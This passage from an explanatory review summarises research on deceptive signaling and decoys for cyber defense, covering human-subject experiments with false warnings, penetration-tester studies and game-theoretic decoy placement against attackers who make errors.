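In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (2020), Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' warnings on 100 online players. Each player took the role of an employee stealing data from one of six computers, while two analysts monitored one computer each. Players saw the rewards, the penalties and the chance that each computer was monitored. After choosing a computer, they might get a warning, with the probability that it was false, and could then attack or withdraw. They played 100 trials and earned two cents per point on top of a $1 payment, up to a total of $5.50.

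The theory predicted that players would go through with 33% of their attacks, but they went through with about 79%. Even if they attacked every time there was no warning, they must have ignored about 69% of the warnings.

Ignoring a warning wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the scheme bluffs as often as it can, which leaves a warned player with an expected payoff of 0 whether he attacks or withdraws. The prediction of 33% assumes that he then withdraws, which is better for the defender. Cranford and colleagues explain the high attack rate by how people learn from experience. Players won more often than they lost, and expecting to win made them persist after a loss. A computer model that stored both its results and its expectations matched the players' attack rate, while a version without the expectations attacked only 49% of the time.

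Warnings can help even when attackers often ignore them. If attackers ignored 69% of the warnings in the air marshal example, the defender would get −0.68, compared with −0.8 without warnings. She could bluff on only half the unprotected flights, so that attacking after a warning would bring an expected loss, but this would leave more flights without a warning. This would improve her result only if attackers then ignored fewer than about 38% of the warnings.

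Cranford and colleagues also designed warnings that adapt to each player. Their model predicted individual choices with 86% to 91% accuracy, but in simulations the adaptive warnings reduced attacks by only 2.7% on average. The team had not yet tested the warnings on people.

Experiments with computer specialists are closer to real intrusions. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports on 138 professional penetration testers, whose job is to break into networks with the owner's permission. Each spent a full day attacking a test network. The researchers varied both whether the network used deception and whether they told participants about it, as *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes. This design can separate the effect of the decoys from that of suspicion.

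Merely believing that deception is present may make attackers less successful, according to pilot studies described in *The Next Wave*, a US National Security Agency review reproduced by the deception company Acalvio. Attackers in the pilots also spent more time on decoys than on real machines and often mistook real machines for decoys. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on individual machines prevented participants from completing a data theft task and left them more confused.

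People may also respond to disguises differently from the attacker in Schlenker and colleagues' model, who cares only about average value. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* found a general preference for certainty. An attacker with this preference might choose a sure 6 over an even chance of 14 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 7 on average.

### Planning for attackers who make errors

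A defender can allow for such behaviour when she places decoys. Rahman and colleagues modelled a network with one decoy, which the defender places at random. The attacker knows the probability of each position. They based the machines on real software flaws, such as the critical Log4Shell flaw in a widely used logging library. They compared the strong Stackelberg plan with one designed for quantal response, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but doesn't always choose the best one.

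In the main 16-machine game, both plans spread the decoy over the same five machines, with slightly different probabilities. The Stackelberg plan would give the defender −76.92 if the attacker broke ties in her favour, but it gets about −77.4 against quantal attackers. The quantal plan did better than the Stackelberg plan in all 36 combinations of assumed and actual rationality, by 0.03 to 0.49 points. It therefore protects the defender if she misjudges how rational the attacker is. It also did better when the attacker's errors followed a different statistical pattern, and by up to 1.08 points when he broke near-ties in the way that hurt her most.

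Rahman and colleagues estimate that this protection lowers the defender's score by 0.4 to 2.4 points across four games. They scored each plan against the attacker it assumes, so the gap includes the benefit the Stackelberg plan gets from assuming that ties break in the defender's favour. When they tested both plans against the same attackers in the main game, the quantal plan did worse in only a few cases, by 0.12 to 0.24 points.

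The benefit in that game is also small. The largest gain in the 36 main comparisons is 0.49 points, less than 1% of the defender's loss. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from a separate test in which they rebuilt the payoffs for 25 different settings. All the attackers were simulated, and the suggested range for the rationality parameter comes from experiments on physical security, so the study doesn't show how often real intruders would make the errors the method is designed to handle.
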